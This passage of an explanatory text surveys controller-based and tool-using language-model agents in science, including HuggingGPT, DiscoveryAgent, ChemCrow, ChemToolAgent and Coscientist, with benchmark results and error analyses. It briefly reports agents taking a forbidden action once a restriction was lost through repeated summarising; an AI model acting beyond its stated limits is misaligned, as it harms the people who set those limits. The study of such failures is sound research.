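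Later evidence suggests that download counts reflect performance poorly. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested the 500 most downloaded models for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. The rank correlation between downloads and performance was never above 0.27 when the team used the models as published, and it was slightly negative in most comparisons after the team fine-tuned them all on the same data. One model ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on a set of English tweets. Its name indicates that it is for German text, so its users may have been happy with it, but download counts don't show what people used a model for.

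Ranking by downloads can also hide the best candidates. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) evaluated more than 2,000 variants of four open language models. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the best popular version scored 83.2% on school mathematics and a rarely downloaded one scored 96.0%. The controller could not have found most of these neglected models by reading descriptions either, since over 90% had no documentation of what they were good at. Kadasi and colleagues found that when authors do report performance, they exaggerate it in about 88% of cases.

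Download counts partly measure how easy a model is to find and use. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that popular ones had longer descriptions and more code examples. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out that automated software also inflates the counts by fetching the same model repeatedly.

In scientific work, the choice of model should depend mainly on whether its training data resembles the sample. A popular object detector trained on everyday photographs may mark the wrong places on a microscope image with high confidence, and HuggingGPT's filter would still let it through because its task type is "object detection". Download counts also change, so HuggingGPT could send the same request to a different model next month and get a different answer.

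A laboratory can avoid both problems by testing candidate models on its own labelled samples and then keeping the one it chooses. This need not take many samples. Kahana and colleagues gave all candidates the same questions, kept the best 100 after the first round, and continued to eliminate the weakest. Using an average of 50 questions per model, their method picked models that ranked, on average, between about second and fourth out of several hundred.

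### What the 2023 tests measured

Shen and colleagues first tested planning on its own. Experts wrote reference plans for 46 complex requests. In 24 of them, called sequential, the tasks form a chain, and in the other 22, called graph, the tasks can branch and rejoin. GPT-4's plans matched the experts' in 41.36% of the sequential cases and 58.33% of the graph cases, while GPT-3.5's plans matched in 18.18% and 20.83%. With so few requests, a single plan changes a score by more than four points. The comparison also covered only the types of task, not their inputs, so a plan that sent the wrong file to the right kind of model still counted as correct.

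A larger planning test used 3,497 requests, but GPT-4 wrote the reference plans. GPT-4 often disagreed with the human experts, so a high score on this test mostly means that a model plans like GPT-4.

Three experts then judged the full system on 130 other requests. The table gives their results with GPT-3.5 as the controller.

| Measure | Task planning | Model selection | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
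| Passing rate: it can run | 91.22% | 93.89% | – |
| Rationality: it suits the request | 78.47% | 84.29% | – |
| Success rate: the result satisfies the request | – | – | 63.08% |

Unsuitable plans and model choices could account for nearly all of HuggingGPT's failures. If errors in planning and selection were independent, only 66% of requests would have both a suitable plan and a suitable model (0.7847 × 0.8429), which is close to the 63% that the system resolved. The paper does not report how the failures overlapped, so this is only a plausible reading. On the same assumption, about 86% of requests would pass both stages (0.9122 × 0.9389), which makes the specialist models look responsible for most of the failures, but a plan can run perfectly and still do the wrong thing. The test also did not compare the system with a single model working alone, so it cannot show whether the controller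 design helped.

These scores are for language models from early 2023. Current models plan much better, and many can read an image directly, so they would not need a specialist model for the invoice.

The final stage can also introduce errors, as one of the paper's examples shows. A user asked what the animal in a picture was and what it was doing. One specialist model identified a tiger. Another gave "sitting" a score of 0.83 and "laying down" 0.74, while a third described a zebra lying on a rock. The controller replied that the animal was a tiger and that it was lying down, with 77.8% confidence, a figure none of the models had produced. It also mentioned an image with boxes drawn on it, although the plan included no object detection. The tiger may well have been lying down, but the reply did not mention that the models had disagreed.

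### Scoring the route separately from the execution

*Route First, See Later* (Mukherjee, Donatelli and Ushizima, 2026) describes ZETA, a system that analyses scientific images and makes such failures easier to locate. A language model reads the request without seeing the image and chooses one of five routes: explain in text, describe, detect (locate an object), count or segment (trace an object's outline). A specialist vision tool then does the work. When a researcher asks how large a crack is, deterministic code calculates the size from the outline, though a wrong outline still gives a wrong size.

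The probability of a correct result is then

*P*(*S*) = *P*(*R*) · *P*(*X* | *R*)

where *S* is overall success, *R* is the choice of the correct route, and *X* is correct execution. HuggingGPT's figures show why it helps to measure both factors. If 86% of its requests had taken the right route, the specialist models would have succeeded on about 74% of those (0.63 / 0.86), and the designers should look for better specialists. If only 66% had taken the right route, the specialists would have succeeded on about 95%, and the designers should improve the planning instead.

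The same multiplication makes long chains unreliable. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), unless something catches mistakes along the way.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested only the routing. They gave five language models 51 requests with two versions of the prompt. One listed the permitted routes and the output format, and the other added rules for matching requests to routes. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the two routes that models most easily confuse.

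| Model | Detection, list only | Detection, with rules | Segmentation, list only | Segmentation, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 6.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 6.2 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| muse-glimmer 30b | 90.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30 | 10 | 18 | 0.0 |

The rules helped most models a great deal with segmentation but made the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, worse. That model also went from recognising every request for a description to recognising none. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 16 segmentation requests and 10 detection requests, so the exact size of each change is uncertain. Still, a schema cannot detect a well-formed call to the wrong tool, so the designer has to state separately when to use each tool and check that the model can follow those instructions.

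### A director that gives most of the work to one agent

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) applies the controller design to long research projects. Its controller, called the director, tests one hypothesis per round. The director writes a short rationale and sends a query to one of a few tool agents, which are language models with tools. The tool agent returns a report in plain text, which the director reads before deciding on the next query. Unlike HuggingGPT, the director can therefore repeat a failed analysis, follow up a surprising result or stop early. Between rounds, a scientist can choose or rewrite the next hypothesis.

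Every run has a web-search agent, a deep-research agent that surveys literature, and an execution agent that writes and runs code. Some runs add an agent for a particular source, such as US census data or a database linking genes to diseases. In three case studies, in astronomy, economics and genomics, the execution agent received 87.5% to 94.6% of the calls within rounds that the team could classify. The director called the other agents mostly when a test needed outside information.

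So although DiscoveryAgent has a controller, one general coding agent handles most of the calls. Counting calls understates the specialists' importance, since a single download of census data can supply many analyses. But HuggingGPT needed a different model for nearly every task, while DiscoveryAgent's execution agent can write whatever analysis the director assigns. This makes DiscoveryAgent more flexible, and it also means that much of the method is newly written code.

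Queen and colleagues compared DiscoveryAgent with a coding agent that had no director and received repeated prompts to continue. On classifying variable stars, DiscoveryAgent working autonomously reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 86.23%, against 84.05% for the coding agent, a statistically significant difference. On predicting the effects of protein mutations, their median rank correlations with laboratory measurements were 0.531 and 0.530, with no detectable difference. DiscoveryAgent reached 0.551 when a scientist chose the hypotheses, but that run also used different models and a different budget. The team did not remove the components one at a time, so the improvement in classifying stars could have come from the director, the memory or the automated reviewer.

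### When a controller is worth the cost

The fairest comparisons keep the language model and the tools the same and change only how the work is organised. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) did this on tasks that combine several kinds of media. GPT-5 scored 53.9% in a single ReAct loop and 72.8% when a controller split the tasks among specialised sub-agents.

*ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-agent designs on 100 tasks drawn from published research on rivers, crops and wetland methane. Nine of the ten designs beat the cheapest single GPT-5 agent, and the best scored nearly three times as high. The score was the share of queries that produced realistic numbers multiplied by the share of scientific targets those numbers met. Most of the improvement came from producing realistic numbers more often, since the numbers themselves were about as good as the single agent's. The best design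 took about four times as long, but a cheaper one gave most of the benefit for less than twice the cost.

Whether a task splits into separate parts seems to matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations with matched tools, prompts and computing budgets. The multi-agent results ranged from an 80.8% relative improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to a 70.0% decline on planning problems where each step constrains the next. Extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent was right more than about 45% of the time, and they were less efficient on tasks that needed many tools. The paper's statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

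Kim and colleagues also found that agents working independently, with nobody checking their outputs before combining them, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked the results. A controller can therefore reduce how much errors build up across stages if it checks the results it passes on. HuggingGPT's controller received the outputs only when it wrote the reply, after the last specialist had finished.

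Other work finds that controllers mainly compensate for weak agents. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that they help data-analysis agents that answer before investigating, but not those that already investigate well. Forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the multi-agent version, recovered only 7% to 37% of the gain, so the benefit did not come only from extra effort. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave a planner and an executor the same model and tools as a single agent. The pair did modestly better with weaker models, but the single agent was consistently more cost-efficient.

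A laboratory that uses a controller should usually give that role to its best model. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings of controllers and specialists for managing buildings and found that a strong controller with lightweight specialists was the best use of a limited budget. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of 8-billion-parameter models matched a single 32-billion-parameter model with tools on GAIA, but only when the controller reasoned before delegating.

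A controller can also be trained to delegate. *SciOrch* (2026) trained a controller to consult expert language models on scientific questions, and its accuracy rose from 40.0% to 45.2% after one iteration. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes controllers that direct models more powerful than themselves.

In scientific work, a controller is easiest to justify when a specialist can do something the general model cannot, such as trace structures in a particular kind of image, or when a project divides into parts that can proceed separately. It is harder to justify when the specialists are only copies of the same model with different instructions and each step depends on the details of the one before.

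### What a text summary leaves out

A single agent keeps its whole working record in one place until it runs out of room. A controller and its sub-agents usually exchange short texts, so if a text omits a detail, the next agent works without it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined 292 attempts by a multi-agent system to build scientific and professional software. In 29 of them, the controller had necessary information but never passed it to the sub-agent writing the code. Among the attempts to build compliance-review tools, those with this problem scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44.

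Restrictions are especially easy to lose. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a rule against an action remained after repeated free-text summarising in only 2.8% of cases, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9%. When the summary had to follow a fixed schema, the rule remained in 72.2% of cases and no agent took the forbidden action. A laboratory's limits on temperature or dose should therefore go in required fields, where software can check for them, rather than in a paragraph that the next agent may shorten.

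Discoveries can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small game worlds, each with hidden rules simple enough to explain in 300 characters. In one test, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left a 300-character note for the next. Depending on the model, the chain of agents lost 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from its history.

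Most of the damage came from writing summaries of summaries. When each note's writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. An agent may not recognise an important clue until several rounds later, and by then a chain of notes has usually dropped it. New agents that received the full record did as well as the single agent, so replacing the agent was not the cause.

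DiscoveryAgent has several steps of this kind. The execution agent returns only a concise summary, the director condenses its own conversation when it gets too long, and a memory system merges each round's report into an accumulated one. Queen and colleagues tried to limit the loss by having the memory system remove only passages it rated low-risk, but they did not measure how much information it still lost. They also kept every query, report and version of the code so a scientist or a separate audit agent could return to the original work.

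They tested the value of that record by altering 25 of 50 claims in DiscoveryAgent's report on variable stars and asking an auditing model to find them. The strongest auditor's F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. In the genomics project, an audit also found a real mistake. The execution agent had treated genes as paralogs (copies descended from one ancestral gene) whenever their names began with the same letters. That put all the genes beginning with "CD" in one family, although many are unrelated, and it undermined that round's conclusion.

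## ChemCrow: eighteen chemistry tools, and a later test of whether they help

DiscoveryAgent would have avoided its mistake with the paralogs if its execution agent had looked the genes up in a database of gene families instead of inventing a shortcut. ChemCrow connects GPT-4 to 18 expert tools of this kind for chemistry, covering organic synthesis, drug discovery and materials design. Bran, Cox and colleagues, mostly at EPFL in Lausanne, the University of Rochester and IBM, introduced it in a 2023 preprint, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, and published the journal version in 2024.

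GPT-4 uses the tools in a ReAct loop, and its prompt tells it to prefer them over its own knowledge. Most of the tools take molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a structure as a line of text (ethanol is `CCO`).

Only some of the ChemCrow tools that GPT-4 calls are deterministic programs, such as the one that computes a molecular weight. Others look up a price or a patent. The reaction tools use IBM's neural networks to predict the product of a reaction or plan a synthesis, and these predictions and plans can be wrong. A few tools, including the literature search, contain their own language model.

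### Making an insect repellent

One of the team's requests was to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent. ChemCrow searched for a suitable compound and settled on DEET, the active ingredient of many sprays. A second tool converted the name to SMILES by looking it up in chemical databases. A third, the reaction planner, found a route to the molecule and translated it into steps that a machine can follow, including solvents and reaction conditions. (ChemCrow also checks requested molecules against lists of controlled chemicals.)

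The last tool sends the steps to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory, which users reach over the internet. RoboRXN checks a procedure before running it and returns messages such as "not enough solvent" or "invalid purify action". Normally a chemist would correct the steps. In ChemCrow, a language model inside the tool reads the messages, edits the steps (for example, by adding solvent), and resubmits them until RoboRXN accepts the procedure. The tool then asks the user for permission and starts the robot.

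In the DEET synthesis, diethylamine and 3-methylbenzoyl chloride were stirred in a steel reactor for an hour at 25 °C. A sample gave a mass spectrometer peak at 192.14, close to the 192 expected for DEET. Given those two reactants, the match is good evidence that the reaction worked, though the published procedure doesn't include a yield.

The automatic repair depends on RoboRXN reporting what is wrong. Its messages concern whether the robot can carry out the steps, so a procedure with enough solvent but the wrong reactant would presumably pass. The final success message to ChemCrow means only that the robot has started.

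ChemCrow made three more compounds on RoboRXN, the known thiourea catalysts named after Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. In one request, the user asked ChemCrow to find a catalyst that speeds up the Diels-Alder reaction, a common way of building rings of carbon atoms. Bran and colleagues note that a chemist with the same tools could probably have got the same results by using them one at a time. ChemCrow's contribution was to choose the tools and pass results between them.

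The one new compound was a chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. A user asked ChemCrow to train a model on a library of chromophores and suggest one that absorbs most strongly at 369 nm. ChemCrow cleaned the data, trained a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) and proposed a molecule. The team synthesised it in two steps, apparently by hand, and measured an absorption peak at 336 nm, 33 nm below the target. One molecule is too few to judge how accurate the predictions were.

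### Why the chemists and the GPT-4 grader disagreed

To compare ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone, the team wrote 14 tasks with expert chemists. Four chemists graded both sets of answers for correctness, reasoning and completeness. The team shuffled the order of the answers and had a model rewrite ChemCrow's answers in the style of an ordinary assistant, so that the graders would not recognize them by their format.

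The chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, most clearly on the harder tasks. They rated the two systems about equally on quality of reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. GPT-4 alone did better on syntheses it could largely recall from its training data, such as paracetamol and DEET. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4 alone, because a few tasks asked for things like the current price of a molecule, which a model without internet access cannot look up.

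The team also had GPT-4 grade the answers in the role of a teacher, and it gave GPT-4 without tools higher marks than ChemCrow. It misgraded the plans for Takemoto's catalyst, for example. ChemCrow proposed a single-step synthesis, which the chemists rated highly. GPT-4's six-step plan started from a molecule with an alcohol group, protected that group, and exposed it again at the end, although the catalyst contains no alcohol. The grader gave this plan the higher mark because it "addresses stereochemistry and protecting group strategies".

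A grader has to work out the structure after each step to see that the plan makes the wrong molecule. GPT-4 could not do this reliably when writing the plan or when grading. It could still recognise answers that were fluent and looked complete, so it rewarded those. Bran and colleagues concluded that a language model cannot replace expert graders when the facts matter and the model lacks them.

GPT-4 sometimes misread correct tool results. The team ran one task five times, asking what happens when hydrogen reacts with 1-chloro-4-ethynylbenzene, which has a triple bond, over two catalysts. With Lindlar's catalyst, the reaction stops at a double bond, while with plain palladium it continues to a single bond. The prediction tool returned the right products every time, but in two of the five runs GPT-4 read the SMILES for the second product as a molecule with a double bond and then explained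 a reaction that had not happened. All five answers also called the first product a "cis" alkene, a term that does not apply because its double bond is at the end of the chain.

### ChemToolAgent: the same models with and without tools

Fourteen tasks are too few to show when tools help. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an improved version of ChemCrow with 29 tools and tested it on more than a thousand questions. They ran it with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared each version with the same model without tools.

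The specialised tasks came from SMolInstruct, a collection of 14 kinds of problem about molecules and reactions, with 50 samples of each. The general questions were exam-style problems from MMLU (school and college level), SciBench (college-level calculations) and GPQA (graduate level). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
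|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic name from structure | 0.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Product of a reaction | 12.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Retrosynthesis (reactants for a product) | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Side effects of a drug | 44.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench chemistry | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

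Tools helped greatly on the specialised tasks. A retrosynthesis answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Many molecules can be made in more than one way, so some of the 58% of answers marked wrong may also have been workable.

On the exam questions, tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, though the differences were small. For example, 9.5 points on the 70 MMLU questions is about seven questions. The exception was Claude on SciBench, where it often used Python for the calculations. ChemCrow did worse still, scoring 43.3% on MMLU with GPT-4o, but some of its tools had stopped working by then.

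The appendix also lists scores for the best specialist models used without a language model. They got 78% on reaction products and 42% on retrosynthesis, the same as GPT-4o with tools. So the gains on these tasks came from the specialist models, while the language model picked the right one and passed it the right molecule. On one test of drug toxicity, adding a language model lowered the score. The best specialist model alone got 90%, GPT-4o with tools got 82%, and Claude with tools got 58%.

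The language model is still useful because it lets a chemist ask questions in plain English and combine several tools. But a laboratory that makes the same prediction thousands of times doesn't need the language model and could call the specialist model directly.

### Three kinds of error

Yu and colleagues had a chemist examine every failure of the GPT-4o version on SMolInstruct and MMLU. They sorted the failures into reasoning, grounding and tool errors. A reasoning error is a mistake in the model's thinking, such as a wrong plan or a misread result. A grounding error is a mistake in the tool call, such as choosing the wrong tool or formatting the input badly. A tool error occurs when the tool fails or returns something false.

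One MMLU question asks what is left after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. The agent used Python to correctly convert the masses to 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. It then correctly wrote that this much rubidium needs 0.00585 moles of bromine. Since 0.0063 is more than 0.00585, some bromine must be left over, but the agent made a reasoning error and concluded that the bromine would run out first.

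In another question, the agent had to find the frequency difference between two carbon-13 signals on a 600 MHz spectrometer. The 600 MHz is the frequency at which the instrument measures hydrogen, and carbon-13 resonates at about a quarter of that. The agent multiplied by 600 instead of about 150, so although Python did the arithmetic correctly, the agent answered 30.7 kHz instead of 7.73 kHz.

A grounding error caused the agent to fail a question about a drug's side effects. The agent put "SMILES:" in front of the structure, and the prediction tool rejected the input as invalid. After making the same mistake with a second tool, the agent asked a general-purpose language model, which speculated and gave the wrong answer. A tool that removed the prefix, or an error message that mentioned it, would probably have fixed this.

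In one example of a tool error, the agent used a web search to find which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity. The search returned silicon and the agent copied it, but the correct answer is calcium.

Tool errors made up over 99% of the 102 failures on SMolInstruct, mostly because the neural networks made wrong predictions. Reasoning errors made up over 90% of the 64 failures on the MMLU exam questions. Better prediction models would therefore mainly raise the SMolInstruct scores, and a better language model would mainly raise the MMLU scores.

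### Two proposed causes

The error counts show where the agent failed, but not why it reasoned worse with tools than without them. Yu and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which they did not test directly.

The first is cognitive load. The model has to understand the question, choose tools, format their inputs and read their outputs, all in one growing text, and may lose track of the chemistry. A result in the paper's appendix fits this idea. When the prompt included five worked examples of tool use, Claude's MMLU score with tools rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above its 78.6% without tools, which also came from a five-example prompt. GPT-4o improved from 71.0% to 75.7% but stayed below its 79.0% without tools. At least part of the loss therefore came from how the prompt introduced the tools.

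A later experiment separated the ways that using tools might lower accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three fairly small models school maths problems, some with irrelevant text added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% when it reasoned in ordinary text, 86.8% when it had to write in the tool-call format but had no tools, 48.8% when it could call a calculator that returned a meaningless placeholder, and 76.6% with a working calculator. By this comparison, the format lowered the score by about 4 points, the calling procedure lowered it by another 38, and real results raised it by 28.

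The last two figures are hard to interpret separately, because a placeholder in the middle of a calculation does harm that a working calculator would not. The overall loss of 14 points is clearer, and it does not depend on the irrelevant text, since the gap was slightly larger on the original problems for all three models. When the calculator simply returned the final answer, the two Qwen models scored a little higher than without tools, so their difficulty was in carrying a calculation through a series of calls. GPT-4.1-mini still reached only 82.2%. On questions that needed facts from several articles, tools lowered the models' scores by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

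The second proposed cause is confusing tool output. The silicon answer is one example, and *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes others. In one, a search returned the wrong value for an identifier that the model already knew. In others, the search returned nothing, and the model reported insufficient information although it could have answered from memory. But confusing output probably explains little of the loss on MMLU, where the chemist attributed fewer than one failure in ten to the tools.

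### Whether the loss persists

In most later comparisons, tools raised the average score of strong models. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models competition mathematics problems, chosen so that Python would help but could not solve them alone. With Python, GPT-5's score rose from 67.5% to 71.9% and Claude Opus 4's from 28.0% to 40.5%. Only GPT-4.1-mini's score fell, from 30.0% to 28.7%.

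With Python available, models also tended to test many cases numerically and stop when a pattern appeared, even though the problem required a proof. This matters in research because a pattern that holds for the first thousand cases may fail later. Among problems that GPT-5 solved both with and without tools, a judge preferred the reasoning in the version without tools 56% of the time. The judge was also GPT-5, and ChemCrow's experience with a GPT-4 grader is a reason for caution. For Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the version with tools. All seven models left out a slightly larger share of the steps in a reference solution when they had tools.

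Scientific software can make a much larger difference. PHREEQC is a widely used program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions that each require a simulation. The agent writes the input file, runs the program and finds the relevant number in its output. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.0% without the program and 83.5% with it. Asking models to reason longer instead changed their scores by at most 8 points in either direction.

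The paper emphasises that each model also got some questions wrong with tools that it had got right without them. Opus gained 97 correct answers and lost 14, and the five stronger models each lost between 10 and 32. The simulator probably replaced guesses with real attempts, some of which failed, and displaced little knowledge. With four options per question, many of the original right answers must have been lucky guesses. Opus got about 17% of all the questions wrong with PHREEQC, and its error rate was about the same on the questions it had got right without it, so having been right before made no difference. Three of the other four models show much the same pattern.

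The way the simulator returned its output mattered more. In one version, the agent received a table of contents and had to request the sections it needed. In the other, it received up to 100,000 characters of raw output. The strongest models did equally well or slightly better with the table of contents, and used fewer tokens. But GPT-5.1 scored 54.0% with the table of contents and 63.5% with the raw output. The simulator raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 38.5% without tools to 47.0% with the raw output, but lowered it to 23.5% with the table of contents, because the model often used up its 24 steps before answering.

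Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the fit between model and tool. *ToolLibGen* (2025) found that tools improved question answering only when they contained useful knowledge or methods, and that the ability to run code did not explain the improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a case in which a Python tool led an older 7-billion-parameter model to a wrong answer, and suggests that a tool works best when the model has already learned to use it. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) supports this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically on chemistry tools. The model scored 91.8% across six kinds of chemistry task, ahead of ChemCrow and of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 running in a ReAct loop.

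Some of ChemCrow's simpler tools may also matter less now. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested 13 models on questions such as what a molecule weighs. Several did worse on questions that involve a lot of arithmetic. The gap seemed to close when they reasoned for longer, though that takes more computation than adding up atomic weights with a fixed program.

None of these comparisons tests a current model on Yu and colleagues' exam questions. On the evidence so far, tools lower the average score mainly when the model is smaller or the interface is awkward. Individual answers can still get worse when the average improves. *ReVision* (2026) compared a large Qwen model with and without tools on 11,572 questions about images. With tools, the model was more accurate on all six sets of questions, but it got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. A laboratory can check its own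 case by running the same questions with and without tools and comparing the individual answers as well as the average.

### Wrong results without an error message

A tool can also run without errors and return a wrong result. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, mostly open ones, on 1,078 chemistry tasks with 75 tools. The best model scored 0.545 out of 1, and stronger models benefited more from the tools. Agents often submitted chemically invalid results even though every tool had run without errors. For example, a quantum-chemistry program given the wrong number of unpaired electrons for a molecule can finish normally and return a plausible energy.

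In that example, the agent gave the tool a bad input. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the tool itself is faulty. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which had changed a digit, shifted the size of the number or flipped its sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Accuracy was as much as 47 points lower than the same model achieved with no calculator.

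When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a warning in the prompt that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86% to 89%. The models were better at noticing errors in problems they could solve themselves, and much worse when the correct answer was above a million. Whether they noticed an error depended more on how many characters it changed than on how large it was, which is a problem in scientific work because a single extra zero makes a dose ten times too large.

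These were 2024 models judging one result at a time. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied newer agents in the middle of longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. The software made one tool call go wrong in each trial. In some trials, the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others, it returned a false value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

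The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a false value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where nothing had gone wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably due to chance. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, detected failures 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but were no more likely to finish the task correctly.

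Kraishan also added an instruction to check every result, which made no measurable difference. Kraishan tested only one wording, on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so this does not contradict the earlier finding that a warning helped. The tasks also differed, since Sun and colleagues gave their models only a single sum, whereas Kraishan's agents had to spot the problem while carrying out a plan.

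Kraishan recommends checking values with software as they enter the model's context. In a system like ChemCrow, a program could check that every atom in a predicted product comes from one of the reactants and return an explicit error if not. Agents usually notice this kind of failure. RoboRXN's message about missing solvent works the same way. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and the atom check would miss a product with the right atoms in the wrong arrangement.

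## Coscientist: four general commands and a laboratory robot

Each of ChemCrow's tools does one chemical job. Coscientist, another GPT-4 agent, has only four general commands: search the web, run Python, read an instrument's manual and start an experiment. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) used it to plan syntheses, operate a laboratory robot and choose reaction conditions. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and one member was at Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose customers operate its instruments over the internet.

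### The four commands

GPT-4 acts as the Planner. Its prompt describes the commands, and the model writes one of them followed by an input, such as a search request or a program.

| Command | What it does | Uses a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| GOOGLE | Searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer | Yes |
| PYTHON | Runs the Planner's code and returns the output | No |
| DOCUMENTATION | Finds the relevant parts of a manual and summarises them if necessary | Yes, for summaries |
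| EXPERIMENT | Runs the Planner's code on laboratory hardware, or gives a person a written procedure | No |

The GOOGLE command starts a second language model, which turns the request into a search query, opens some of the results and writes an answer. The Planner reads only this answer. In the preprint of this work, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) report that the software kept the first ten results and dropped any PDFs. In the robot experiments, Coscientist retrieved Wikipedia pages in about half of cases, and chemistry journals were also among its top five sources.

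PYTHON runs the Planner's code in a Docker container, which isolates it from the rest of the user's computer. The Planner can write any program, including one that deletes files by mistake, so PYTHON needs this protection much more than a tool that only calculates molecular weights would. The container does not check whether the code's calculations make sense.

### What the model has to supply itself

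With so few tools, the Planner has to supply most of the method. When the team asked for a synthesis of ibuprofen, it found the right first step online, a reaction between isobutylbenzene and acetic anhydride. It then wrote a program to work out how much isobutylbenzene would give 100 mg of the drug:

0.1 g ÷ 206.28 g/mol × 134.22 g/mol = 0.0651 g.

The interpreter did the arithmetic correctly. But the Planner had written both molar masses into the program, and the calculation assumed that every molecule of isobutylbenzene would become ibuprofen. The synthesis has several more steps, each losing some material, so this amount would give less than 100 mg. A purpose-built tool could look up the molar masses and require an expected yield for each step.

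The Planner made a worse mistake with the sweetener aspartame. The search answer described aspartame as a methyl ester, but the Planner calculated quantities for a synthesis from plain phenylalanine, so the product would have lacked the methyl group. ChemCrow's reaction tools take molecules as SMILES, so a program could compare the predicted product with the target. Coscientist could have written such a check in Python, but it was not required to.

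With general commands, nobody has to foresee the task. The Planner can also repair its own code. In one calculation, it tried to use a Python package missing from the container, read the error message and rewrote the program without the package. The new version printed nothing, so the Planner added a print command.

### Learning an instrument from its manual

The team's robot was an Opentrons OT-2, which runs Python programs and moves measured volumes of liquid between the small wells of plastic plates. Its heater-shaker, a module that warms and mixes a plate, came out after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so GPT-4 had to get the module's commands from the manual.

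The whole manual would have taken up too much of the prompt, so the software used embeddings to select the relevant parts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computed an embedding for each of the manual's 14 sections and for each question the Planner asked, then returned the sections closest to the question, up to a limit of 7,800 tokens. An embedding search can find the heater-shaker section when the Planner asks how to "warm and mix" a plate, which a keyword search might miss.

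Emerald Cloud Lab was harder because it uses its own programming language, which GPT-4 had not learned. The team gave the DOCUMENTATION module a guide to the laboratory's functions, and the module found the right function for every request they tried. A separate copy of GPT-4 then summarized that function's documentation, keeping the code syntax, and the Planner used the summary to write a command.

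Learning a tool this way avoids the retraining that Toolformer needs, and a laboratory can update the manual whenever an instrument changes. It also provides a fair test of the model. The Coscientist researchers recommend testing models on information that appeared after their training, so that the models cannot answer from memory (Smith, 2025, *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*). The heater-shaker was an early test of this kind.

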